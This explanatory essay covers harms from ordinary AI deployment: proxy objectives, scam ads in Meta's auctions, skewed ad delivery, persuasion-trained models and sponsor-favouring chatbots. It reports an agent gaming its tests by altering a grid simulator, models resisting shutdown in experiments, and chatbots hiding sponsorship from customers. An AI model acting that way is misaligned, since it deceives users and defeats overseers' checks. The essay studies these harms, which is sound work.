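# Harm from the ordinary use of AI in advertising, finance and infrastructure

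## How can a system that works as intended cause harm?

Software now makes many of the small commercial decisions that people used to make. It picks the advertisement beside a news story, buys and sells shares, sets airline fares and shifts load around power grids and data centres. Most of this works well enough that nobody notices it, but some of it harms people, who may lose money to fraud, get a worse price than their neighbour or lose power. These harms usually happen while the software is still under human control. Researchers disagree about how serious they are and whether they deserve more attention than the possibility that AI systems might one day take control away from people.

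An *optimisation system* is software that chooses actions to raise a measured score, called its *objective*. The feed in a video app, for example, might choose clips to increase the number of minutes a viewer keeps watching. The company would presumably rather measure whether viewers enjoy themselves but has no way to, so it uses minutes watched as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. An *externality* is a harm that falls on people who have no part in the decision and that the objective leaves out. When a navigation app sends commuters down a residential street to save each of them two minutes, the noise is an externality for the households there.

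A *language model* is a system trained on text to write and respond in ordinary language, such as a chatbot that drafts a letter to a landlord. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser and a payment account, so that it can plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. For example, an agent asked to book a weekend away can search for trains, compare hotels and pay. *Ordinary deployment* means the use of any of these systems in normal commercial or public operation, including foreseeable failures and abuses. A bank's fraud filter is in ordinary deployment both when it stops a thief and when it blocks the card of an honest customer on holiday.

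People often deal with such systems without knowing it. Baumann notes in his dissertation, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (University of Zurich, 2025), that loan officers present decisions an algorithm has largely made, and that insurers show customers only the final output of a personalised pricing model. In his view, the underlying problem is that developers typically tune these models for accurate prediction and efficient operation, while society also expects them to be fair.

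### What the score leaves out

The mismatch fits into two short expressions. Let *a* be an action, such as putting a particular ad in a particular slot. Let U(a) be the score that the system earns from it, and H(a) the harm that the system does not measure. Then:

- the system picks the *a* that maximises U(a);
- society would want the *a* that maximises U(a) − H(a).

If H is zero, or the same for every available action, both rules pick the same *a*. If H differs between two actions, *a* and *b*, the system still prefers *b* whenever U(b) > U(a), however small the margin. Society is worse off with *b* whenever H(b) − H(a) > U(b) − U(a). The first condition doesn't include H, so the system can choose *b* for one extra cent of revenue however much unmeasured harm it causes, without anyone wanting the harm or knowing about it.

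Subtracting H from U is a simplification because it puts both on one scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a proxy and its target may come in different units. Somebody has to decide how much ad revenue offsets a pensioner's lost savings. The formula also counts the operator's whole score as a benefit, which overstates the benefit if the score is clicks. Where the score is a poor measure of what people want, H must also include the shortfall.

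### When a stronger optimiser makes things worse

A stronger optimiser finds actions with higher U, because it searches more of them or searches better. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of how this can affect H. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Letting both trains run straight is worth 0.9 to people. Turning only one train delays it, which is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on the train. Turning both causes a crash, worth 0. The agent's objective matches these values except that it scores the crash at 1.0, so H is 1 for the crash and 0 for the other three outcomes.

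An agent that sets the switches at random crashes the trains a quarter of the time. Cross and colleagues also describe an optimiser that starts from equal odds and picks each option with probability proportional to e^(kU), where *k* is how hard it optimises. Putting the junction's values into that formula gives a 25% chance of a crash at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50. The objective is the same in each case, but it gives the wrong value to one of the four states, and harder optimisation makes the system more likely to choose that state.

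Their general result for a finite world is that, if people regard no state as perfect, an objective that may be wrong about even a single state can be catastrophic, though it need not be. If the error had instead undervalued one of the slow routes, the agent would still have sent both trains straight on, and a stronger agent would have done so more reliably.

Real systems probably trade a little of one thing for a little of another more often than they have one disaster hidden among good options. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) has a better model of such trade-offs. Its example is a content recommendation platform where ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being matter equally. Because attention is finite, the sum of the squares of these four quantities cannot exceed 100. The designers score the system only on revenue and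 engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The figures below are invented, but they obey that constraint, with a minimum of zero for each quantity.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Measured score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
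| Full optimisation | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Diversity and well-being fall by four points as the score rises by its first eight, which is a good trade. They fall by another ten as the score rises by its last four. The company's chart tracks the score, so it shows improvement throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of overshoot is certain only under some conditions. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one of the quantities left out of the objective must be able to fall low enough to matter. They also prove that there are two ways to avoid it. If the system leaves the unmeasured quantities as it found them, every gain in score is a real gain. If people keep revising the objective as conditions change, an optimiser that wastes nothing can keep producing improvements,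 provided it does not change the world faster than people can react. They concede that the first remedy is hard to build, because the list of things to leave alone is long and mostly unknown.

Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Goodhart's original observation concerned monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once officials used them for control; Strathern later gave it the familiar form, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent mathematics that separates three cases. Which case applies depends on how extreme the gap between proxy and goal, H in the notation above, can get compared with the goal itself. If rare, enormous benefits are likelier than rare, enormous harms, harder optimisation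 keeps helping. As extreme values of H become more likely, harder optimisation first becomes useless and then does damage. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions, and a designer can hardly know the distribution of a harm that nobody measures.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that not every proxy is dangerous. Sometimes raising U lowers H, as when a delivery firm plans routes to save fuel and also cuts exhaust fumes. Sometimes a fine or a tax makes part of H count in U. The record so far is also milder than the theorems. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most published examples of "reward hacking", where a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that designers can usually patch the objective afterwards. They prove that a suitably limited optimiser can beat the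 starting level of performance even with a crude proxy, while a sufficiently capable one ends in catastrophe. The proof of catastrophe relies on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals little or nothing about the value of others.

An ad auction is also very different from the open-ended agents in these proofs. It can choose little more than which ad goes in which slot and at what price, which limits the harm from any single choice. But it makes that choice an enormous number of times a day, so even a small H per choice can add up to a large total.

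### Four routes to harm

The U − H gap opens in different ways in different industries, and the remedy depends on which way.

A system that works as intended can cause harm when its target is a poor proxy for the real goal. Marklund and colleagues imagine a utility that hands the software for its power grid to a coding agent and scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes improve its scores but bring the grid closer to a major blackout. Poor proxies have also caused harm in practice. Baumann recounts how a widely used algorithm for finding high-need patients used healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs, so fewer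 Black patients received the support they needed.

Harm can also arise when the score measures exactly what the operator wants. If an ad auction sells a slot to a scam advertiser who pays well, the platform and the advertiser both profit, while the person who falls for the scam bears the loss. This loss is an externality that the calculation leaves out, so estimating revenue more accurately does not help the victim.

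Harm can also come from the interaction of several systems, each of which may look fine on its own. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes while trading programs reacted to one another's orders. Such harm depends on the combined actions of programs controlled by different firms, so no firm can find it by testing its own program in isolation.

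The remaining route is failure and misuse. A control program misreads a broken sensor and cuts power to a district, or a criminal uses a working tool to do harm. Neither quite fits "working as intended", but a company that deploys software at scale should expect some of each. Unlike the other routes, failure also hurts the operator. A blackout worsens the utility's own performance, so the utility has a reason to prevent it, which an ad platform may lack when the loss falls on strangers. The routes can overlap, as when a scam ad is both misuse by the advertiser and an externality of the auction.

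In AI research, much of this way of thinking goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster and its score doesn't penalize breaking vases. The paper explicitly links such side effects to negative externalities. It also describes an advertising algorithm that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still, until a brief burst of clicks turns into permanent dominance. At the time, the researchers expected engineers to catch such faults in testing, or to replace the system after a temporary loss of revenue. The paper covers accidents but not deliberate misuse, and it argues that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios, which could invite needless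 speculation.

### The contrast: takeover

In a *takeover scenario*, AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes. The argument for taking it seriously starts from the same gap between score and goal. Maier and colleagues reason that developers can never write down everything they want, so a trained system will end up pursuing something slightly different. An agent with almost any goal does better if it stays switched on, gathers resources and avoids modification. Strong optimisation would therefore favour agents that resist correction. Past some level of ability, people could no longer contain them and might never regain control. As early signs, Maier and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which AI models tried to avoid being shut down. Critics dispute that self-preservation and the pursuit of power follow so reliably from having a goal, and Marklund and colleagues, who share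 the concern, acknowledge considerable disagreement about how likely a takeover is. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces many of the field's disputes over urgency and resources to this disagreement. Some researchers think uncontrollable agents will eventually be possible if the technology keeps developing, while others put the probability near zero for the foreseeable future.

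*Mundane harm* is harm from ordinary deployment, such as fraud, discrimination, market disruption or an outage. "Mundane" describes how the harm arises, not how severe it is. A week without electricity across half a continent would count as mundane if a badly chosen objective or a faulty update had caused it, even though it could kill a great many people. Bristow and colleagues explain that the more common labels, "near-term" and "long-term", are misleading because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and failures to control AI systems may do significant harm within a decade, if they have not already.

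## Why do automated ad auctions spread scams and skew who sees an offer?

When someone scrolling through Instagram reaches a space for an ad, software has already auctioned it. Before the auction, each advertiser chose an audience (women over 50 in Ohio, say) and a budget. The platform then automatically chooses which people in that audience see the ad, a step called *ad delivery*.

Meta's Instagram explains on a help page that its machine learning models give each competing ad a "total value score" and show the ad with the highest one. The score depends mainly on the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad and the estimated action rate, which is the predicted chance that this particular person will do what the advertiser wants, such as buy a coat. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a similar ranking by bid, campaign goals and quality score.

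In its simplest form the calculation is:

score = bid × predicted chance of the desired action + quality adjustment

Multiplying the bid by the chance of a sale converts an offer for a sale into an offer for one showing of the ad. An advertiser who will pay $20 for a sale, and whose ad has a 1% chance of producing one, is in effect offering 20 cents to show it. The formula also favours ads that people respond to. In *how to win the meta ad auction*, a guide for marketers, Jon Loomer argues that the ads users see would be far less relevant if only bids counted. Loomer adds that Meta usually sets the bids itself, aiming for as many of the desired actions as the budget will buy.

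### How a scam wins

In an invented example, an honest shop and a fake shop both advertise coats. The honest shop makes $20 on each coat, so it bids $20 per sale, and the system predicts a 1% chance that its ad will lead to a sale. The fake shop charges $60 and never sends the coat. It has almost no costs, so it can afford to bid $60 per sale. Shoppers are warier of its ad, and the system predicts only a 0.5% chance of a sale. If the quality adjustment is the same for both, the honest ad scores $0.20 and the scam scores $0.30, so the scam wins.

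If the winner pays the lowest amount that would still have won, the fraudster pays $0.20 per showing, or $40 per sale, and keeps $20 of every $60. Each showing costs the person who sees it $0.30 on average (0.5% of $60), and the score doesn't include that loss.

Suppose the platform suspects the fake shop but isn't sure. It divides the shop's score by some number as a penalty instead of banning it.

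| Penalty on the scam | Scam's score | Honest ad's score | Winner | Winner pays per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.300 | $0.20 | Scam | $0.20 |
| Divide by 1.4 | $0.214 | $0.20 | Scam | $0.28 |
| Divide by 1.6 | $0.188 | $0.20 | Honest ad | $0.19 |

With a divisor of 1.4, the scam needs $0.28 before the penalty to match the honest ad's $0.20, so it pays $0.28. The fraudster now spends $56 to make each $60 sale and may give up. Until he does, the platform collects $56 of every $60 he steals and earns 40% more from the slot than it did with no penalty. At a divisor of 1.6, the honest ad wins and the platform's income falls to about $0.19. The platform earns the most with a divisor just under 1.5, the point at which the scam stops winning. Real scams beat their rivals by different margins, so any single penalty will make some of them lose the auction and raise the price for the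 rest.

The predicted chance also differs from person to person. Suppose someone has clicked on a similar scam before, and the system raises its prediction for that person from 0.5% to 1%. The scam's score doubles to $0.60. Dividing by 1.6 lowers it to $0.375, which still easily beats the honest ad, and only a divisor above 3 would stop it. The prediction may be accurate, but a person who is more likely to respond to a scam also needs more protection from it. A click can also matter at the earlier stage, when the audience is chosen. Social Media Today quotes Facebook's explanation that audiences can consist of people who have taken an action such as clicking on an ad.

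### What Reuters found in Meta's documents

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that describe much the same process. According to the documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system tries to match ads to each user's interests. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the Reuters article and several that followed.

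Late in 2024, Meta projected internally that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. This category includes illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. Two narrower estimates covered only "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. Users saw about 15 billion of these a day, and Meta earned about $7 billion a year from them. If both figures are right, Meta earned roughly an eighth of a cent each time it showed one of these ads, too little for any single auction to have mattered much to anyone at the company.

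The rules for banning advertisers did matter. Meta's automated systems estimate how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company bans the advertiser only if that estimate is at least 95%. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraud, H the harm from letting a fraud carry on and B the harm from banning an honest business. Banning does less harm on average when pH > (1 − p)B, so 95% is the break-even point only if B is 19 times H. Wrongly banning an honest shop, which can presumably appeal, seems unlikely to be 19 times worse than leaving a fake one open. The threshold makes more sense from Meta's side, because Meta loses revenue whichever kind of advertiser it bans. This calculation assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate and that the only alternative to a ban is doing nothing.

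Since 2024, Meta has made likely scammers who fall below the threshold pay more to win an auction, as in the coat example. It calls these charges *penalty bids*. According to Reuters, Meta would sell fewer scam ads but make more from those it sold, which would offset some of the lost revenue. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that later tests showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total ad revenue. If so, the penalties cost Meta money overall, which counts against the suspicion that it designed them to profit from scams.

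Meta found in 2024 that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. It kept doing business with the company and charged it more. Reuters reporters who went looking for Tengze's listed address found a residential street in a mountain town, but the address did not exist. Meta says it later cut ties with the company. The documents also describe rules that favoured big spenders. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had collected at least eight flags for financial fraud, but let some "High Value Accounts" stay after more than 500 strikes.

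In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, about $135 million. That limit covered revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams. By another internal estimate, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, so the limit was less than 4% of the income from those ads. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

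Meta's staff had measured the harm, at least roughly, so this case doesn't fit the simplest account of optimisation, in which a harm continues because nobody has measured it. They had also compared it with the likely penalties of up to $1 billion in fines, which, according to one document, would almost certainly be less than the revenue at stake. People set the ban threshold and the enforcement budget, even though the auction produced the scam ads without anyone choosing each one.

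### Meta's reply, and the evidence from outside

Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later found that the true figure was lower, because the estimate had included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give the new figure. He also said the documents presented a selective view, and that Meta had made the estimate to justify spending more on fighting fraud. According to Stone, user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reports that Meta's count for the full year was over 159 million ads, 92% of them removed before anyone complained. According to its internal plans, Meta aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in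 2027.

None of these figures measures how many scam ads people still see. Removals can rise because the company is catching more scams or because fraudsters are posting more, and complaints can fall because users have given up. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Those reports concerned messages, so they are little direct evidence about ads, but Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* cites the failure rate as a reason not to celebrate a fall in reports too quickly. It also points out that no large platform publishes how common scams are, so outsiders can't properly compare Meta with its rivals.

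Some evidence doesn't rely on the leaked documents. A Reuters reporter bought ads that promised a return of 10% a week, using agencies linked to Meta's Chinese partners. Meta began to run them within 20 minutes, and more than 20,000 people saw them. This was one small test, made through a channel that Meta treated with special leniency. The European Commission's investigation was much larger. Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* reports that the Commission found millions of deceptive ads with billions of views in the EU, and reached a preliminary view in 2026 that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Meta firmly rejects the finding. Lawsuits over scam ads are weaker evidence because no court has yet tested their allegations, and the one described in CBS News' *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California* cites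 the Reuters investigation.

Some of the fraud would certainly have happened without paid ads. Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users also faced 22 billion "organic" scam attempts a day, such as fake dating profiles and bogus classified listings, which involve no paid advertising. But the amount of fraud in paid ads seems to depend on what the platform does. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from scams, gambling and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and resumed admitting new Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had climbed to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not order its end. This was not a controlled experiment, but the fall and rebound are hard to explain if enforcement made no difference.

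Scam ads in Taiwan fell after the government required platforms to verify every advertiser's identity. But many of the same advertisers had also chosen to advertise in other countries and still had budget available, so Meta's algorithms showed their ads more often there. Meta staff wrote that the revenue had moved to those countries and that the harm would move with it. When an ad system works across borders, a rule that succeeds in one country can shift harm to others unless the platform removes the advertiser everywhere.

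Goodhart's law also applied to the measure regulators used in Japan. They checked Meta's performance by searching its public Ad Library for scams. Meta's staff worked out which keywords people were using there, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. The results soon looked much cleaner. Stone says that deleting an ad from the library also deletes it from the platform, which is true and means some users did benefit. But the staff were removing the ads a regulator was likely to find, so the searches no longer gave a fair idea of how many remained.

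### Why honest ads reach some groups more than others

Honest advertisers face a different problem in the same auction. An employer may want a job ad to reach men and women equally but later find that mostly men saw it. Researchers call this *skew* in ad delivery. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) note in *Into the Unknown* that it can amount to discrimination when the ad is for housing, a job or credit. They describe three main causes, each of which affects the auction differently.

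The first is predicted relevance, which enters through the estimated action rate. If the system has learned that men respond more to a certain kind of ad, it gives that ad a higher score when the viewer is a man. In 2019, Ali and colleagues found that Facebook delivered bodybuilding ads to an audience that was over 80% male. Few people would object to that result, but the system makes the same kind of prediction about ads for software jobs, and its predictions tend to follow existing stereotypes. In 2013, Sweeney found that Google's AdSense was more likely to show ads for arrest records alongside Black names than white ones.

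Competition between advertisers can skew who sees an ad even when the platform predicts the same response rate for everyone. Suppose an employer bids $20 per response for a job ad, and men and women are each predicted to respond 1% of the time. The ad then scores $0.20 for both. If the best rival ad scores $0.15 for men but $0.25 for women, because shops are keen to reach women, the job ad wins every slot in front of a man and loses every slot in front of a woman. Lambrecht and Tucker found this pattern in a 2019 study of ads for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The ads were meant to be gender-neutral, but more men saw them because demand from other advertisers made women more expensive to reach, which removing stereotypes from the platform's predictions would not have changed.

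Lastly, groups may really differ in how often they respond. It is hard to tell a real difference from a stereotype by looking only at who saw the ad, but the remedy depends on which it is, because a platform can get both fairer delivery and more clicks only if the prediction it corrects is false.

### What Meta changed after 2022

In 2022 Meta settled with the US Justice Department over ad delivery that favoured some users by race or gender. It agreed to build a delivery process for sensitive ads, now called the Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people who see an ad with all the users who were eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to make the two groups more alike. According to Corpus and Koenecke, it corrects for age, gender and race. Advertisers must declare ads for housing, jobs or credit, which then go through the system automatically, and other advertisers can opt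 in.

It applies a fairly narrow standard and covers only Meta's platforms. If 60% of the eligible users are men, an audience that is 60% men counts as fair, even if the advertiser wanted half. Advertisers also can't ask it to correct for other characteristics, such as language. A California campaign for a food benefit could have used that option, because its ads consistently reached too few Spanish speakers.

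Some advertisers can instead use a *budget split*, which means running separate campaigns for, say, men and women and deciding how much to spend on each. In 2025 Imana and colleagues compared the two methods and found that the budget split gave advertisers more control for less money. But US advertisers may not target by demographic group when the ad is for housing, jobs or credit. The rule is meant to stop deliberate discrimination, but it also prevents these advertisers from using a budget split to correct accidental discrimination.

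### A test with a real government campaign

Public services don't face that restriction, so Corpus and Koenecke could try a budget split with a US state agency. The agency was using Google Search ads to promote a website with advice and grants for small businesses. Women had long been underrepresented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally. It had been running one campaign set to get the most clicks and another set to get *conversions*, which here meant further clicks on something useful within the site. Over 31 weeks in 2024, the first campaign consistently skewed towards men, while the second had no consistent skew.

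Google doesn't know everyone's gender. It guesses from people's settings and browsing, and labels the rest "unknown". Earlier audits left these people out. That is risky for a public service, because people who leave little trace online are more likely to be poor, and non-binary people may also end up in this group. Google lets advertisers target men or women but not the unknown group alone, so the researchers alternated between two pairs of campaigns. In one pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men plus unknowns. In the second pair, one targeted men and the other targeted women plus unknowns. Half the money went to each side, for six weeks in early 2025.

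| Men's share, among users with a gender label | Original campaign | One gender only | One gender plus unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click campaign: spending | 56.3% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| Click campaign: showings | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Conversion campaign: showings | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

Corpus and Koenecke present the version with unknowns as a useful middle ground. That seems fair for spending, but the evidence is thin for the number of times people saw the ad. In the click campaign, men's share of showings moved from 55.0% to 54.7%, and the 99% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 53.3% to 56.1%, so there may have been no change. At the scale of the original campaign, the difference would be about 400 more women, compared with over 4,000 with the one-gender version. The comparison is also between different months of the year. In the conversion campaign, the split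 was closer to even with unknowns included, while the one-gender version overshot and favoured men.

The click campaign's first two rows also show why splitting the money equally wasn't enough. Under one-gender targeting, half the money was spent on men, but they received 52.2% of the showings, which implies that showing the ad to a woman cost about 10% more. To even out the showings at those prices, the agency would have had to spend around 52 cents of every dollar on women. Prices change, so Corpus and Koenecke recommend adjusting the split during a campaign.

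These percentages leave out users whose gender is unknown, and nobody can say how many of them are women. In most of the possibilities the researchers simulated, the new design still came closer to parity than the original, but the skew towards men grew if the unknown users were mostly men. Buying the missing data might not help, since earlier studies found that the labels data brokers sell are less accurate than a coin toss.

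### The case against equal delivery

A serious argument against equal delivery is that it lowers performance when groups respond at different rates, even if every prediction is correct. Baumann and others make this argument in a 2024 paper, which Corpus and Koenecke summarise. Suppose 3% of men and 2% of women click on an ad. Showing it 10,000 times to men brings 300 clicks, while splitting those showings evenly between men and women brings 250. The platform makes no error by showing the ad only to men, and an advertiser paying for clicks would have good reason to object to the even split.

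How much this matters depends on whether clicks are what the advertiser wants. The state agency wanted people to know that help existed, and clicks were only a proxy for that. In its own data, men clicked more often in the click campaign, but women were slightly more likely to go on and use the site in the conversion campaign. An agency that judged the ads by clicks would have seen equal delivery as a sacrifice, even though it might not have reduced conversions.

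The extra cost is harder to dismiss. In the agency's campaigns, the price per thousand showings rose as the targeting narrowed, and the one-gender version was the most expensive. On a fixed budget, the agency could then reach a more balanced but smaller audience, and fewer women might see the ad even though their share of the audience has risen. Whether that's worth it surely depends on the service. Corpus and Koenecke suggest that public agencies also consider looking beyond online ads. They cite a health insurance programme in Georgia that missed its enrolment target despite hundreds of thousands of dollars of Google and Meta advertising. Outside auditors recommended working with public libraries and faith groups.

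## What changes when language models write the ads or carry them in their answers?

In the auctions described so far, people wrote the ads and software decided who saw them. A company can now have a language model write thousands of versions of an ad and train it on the versions that people choose. It can also put ads inside a conversation, so that the software a customer asks for advice is also recommending the advertised product.

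### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how learning from an audience's preferences affects a model's honesty. They used two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

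Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter British actor who hates being typecast. Each character read two pitches, commented on them and chose which product to buy. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the pitch that most of the characters had chosen, a method known as *rejection fine-tuning*. In a variant they call *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments, which could teach it why they preferred one pitch to the other.

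Training usually helped a model beat its own untrained version. Llama won 56.3% of sales contests after rejection fine-tuning, and Qwen won 57.5% of social media contests after text feedback. Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved. The paper describes Llama's result as a 6.3% increase in sales, but every character had to buy one of the two products, so only the split between them could change.

El and Zou used GPT-4o to check each message for honesty. It checked the sales pitches for conduct that US law might treat as unfair or deceptive, and the statements and posts for numbers that weren't in the source, which the paper counts as disinformation. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the source article gave it as at least 78.

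| Messages flagged | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, misrepresentation in sales pitches | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, disinformation in campaign statements | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Llama, disinformation in posts | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
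| Qwen, disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |

The paper's abstract pairs the 6.3% sales gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales rose 6.3% and its misrepresentation rose 5.7%, while with text feedback they rose 5.9% and 14.0%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation, and these figures come from different models as well as different methods.

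The 14.0% rise is also only about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set three times, and its percentages convert to 18, 26 and 26 flagged pitches for the untrained model and 28, 26 and 26 after text feedback. A difference that small could easily come from the checker's inconsistency. The evidence from Qwen's posts is much better, because the flagged share nearly tripled after text feedback and the three checks gave similar results. But Llama's posts also became more popular with the audience, and they contained fewer invented numbers than before.

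El and Zou repeated the experiment with an imaginary audience of characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language again rose on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, so some of the original results seem to depend on who is in the audience.

Real people also judged Llama's pitches. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), participants said the pitch written after text feedback would make them more likely to buy than the one written before it. The simulation had predicted 55.9%, so the simulated buyers were a decent guide to what people preferred. However, the significance test treats all 925 answers as independent, although they came from only 38 people. Participants also didn't spend any money. The result doesn't fit well with the paper's main claim either. Three extra flagged pitches in 1,024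 can't explain a preference six points above an even split, so unless GPT-4o missed a lot of deception, Llama mostly became more persuasive in other ways.

Simulated buyers never receive the product. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. A real customer might notice, return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the effect. The size of any reduction would depend on whether the seller trains the model on returns and complaints or only on the initial sale.

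### When the adviser earns a commission

The owner of a travel assistant has no financial reason to favour one flight over another if it earns the same amount from each. If one airline pays a commission, the best flight for the customer may no longer be the most profitable one for the owner. Search engines have long had this conflict of interest, but their users can see several results and skip the ads. An assistant may give a single recommendation in its own words, and the customer may take it for impartial advice.

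Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether 23 models would favour a sponsor over the user. Each model acted as a booking assistant, with background instructions that encouraged it to favour certain airlines but didn't require it to. It had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The developers of these models have since released newer ones, which may behave differently.

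Promoting a product because an employer asked, as a shop assistant might promote the store's own brand, is harder to defend when the customer doesn't know about the arrangement. In another test, the customer asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average they didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been among the most reluctant to recommend the more expensive flight, didn't disclose it at least 95% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so checking only for lies would have missed the problem.

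The models also treated customers differently according to apparent wealth. They recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64.1% of the time and to disadvantaged ones 48.6% of the time. To separate concern for the customer from concern for the company, the researchers fitted this equation to each model's choices:

chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α − β × extra cost ÷ customer's wealth + γ × commission)

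Here σ turns any number into a probability, and α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor. β measures how strongly the model responds to what the extra cost means for this customer, and γ measures how strongly it responds to the company's commission. Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations depended much more on the customer's wealth than on the commission. For customers with $500, the model recommended the sponsored flight 15% of the time at a 1% commission and 10% of the time at a 20% commission. For customers with $200,000, the rates were 93% and 90%. An ad auction would have responded to the larger payment, whereas this model followed a hint from its operator, and did so more often when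 the customer could afford the fare. A company that rewarded its assistant during training for commission earned might get behavior closer to an auction's, but neither the replication nor the original study tested that.

### What a customer can do about it

Maier and colleagues also ran the flight test on ten open models and looked for something a customer could type to avoid the sponsored recommendation.

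| What the customer added | Sponsored recommendations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The last request cut the rate about 47-fold. The paper's title attributes this to the table, but the request also tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. These models may simply follow a clear request from the customer over a vague hint from the company. Such a request helps a customer who already knows that price matters most. It would probably help less with a mattress or an insurance policy, where the customer is asking partly because they don't know how to choose.

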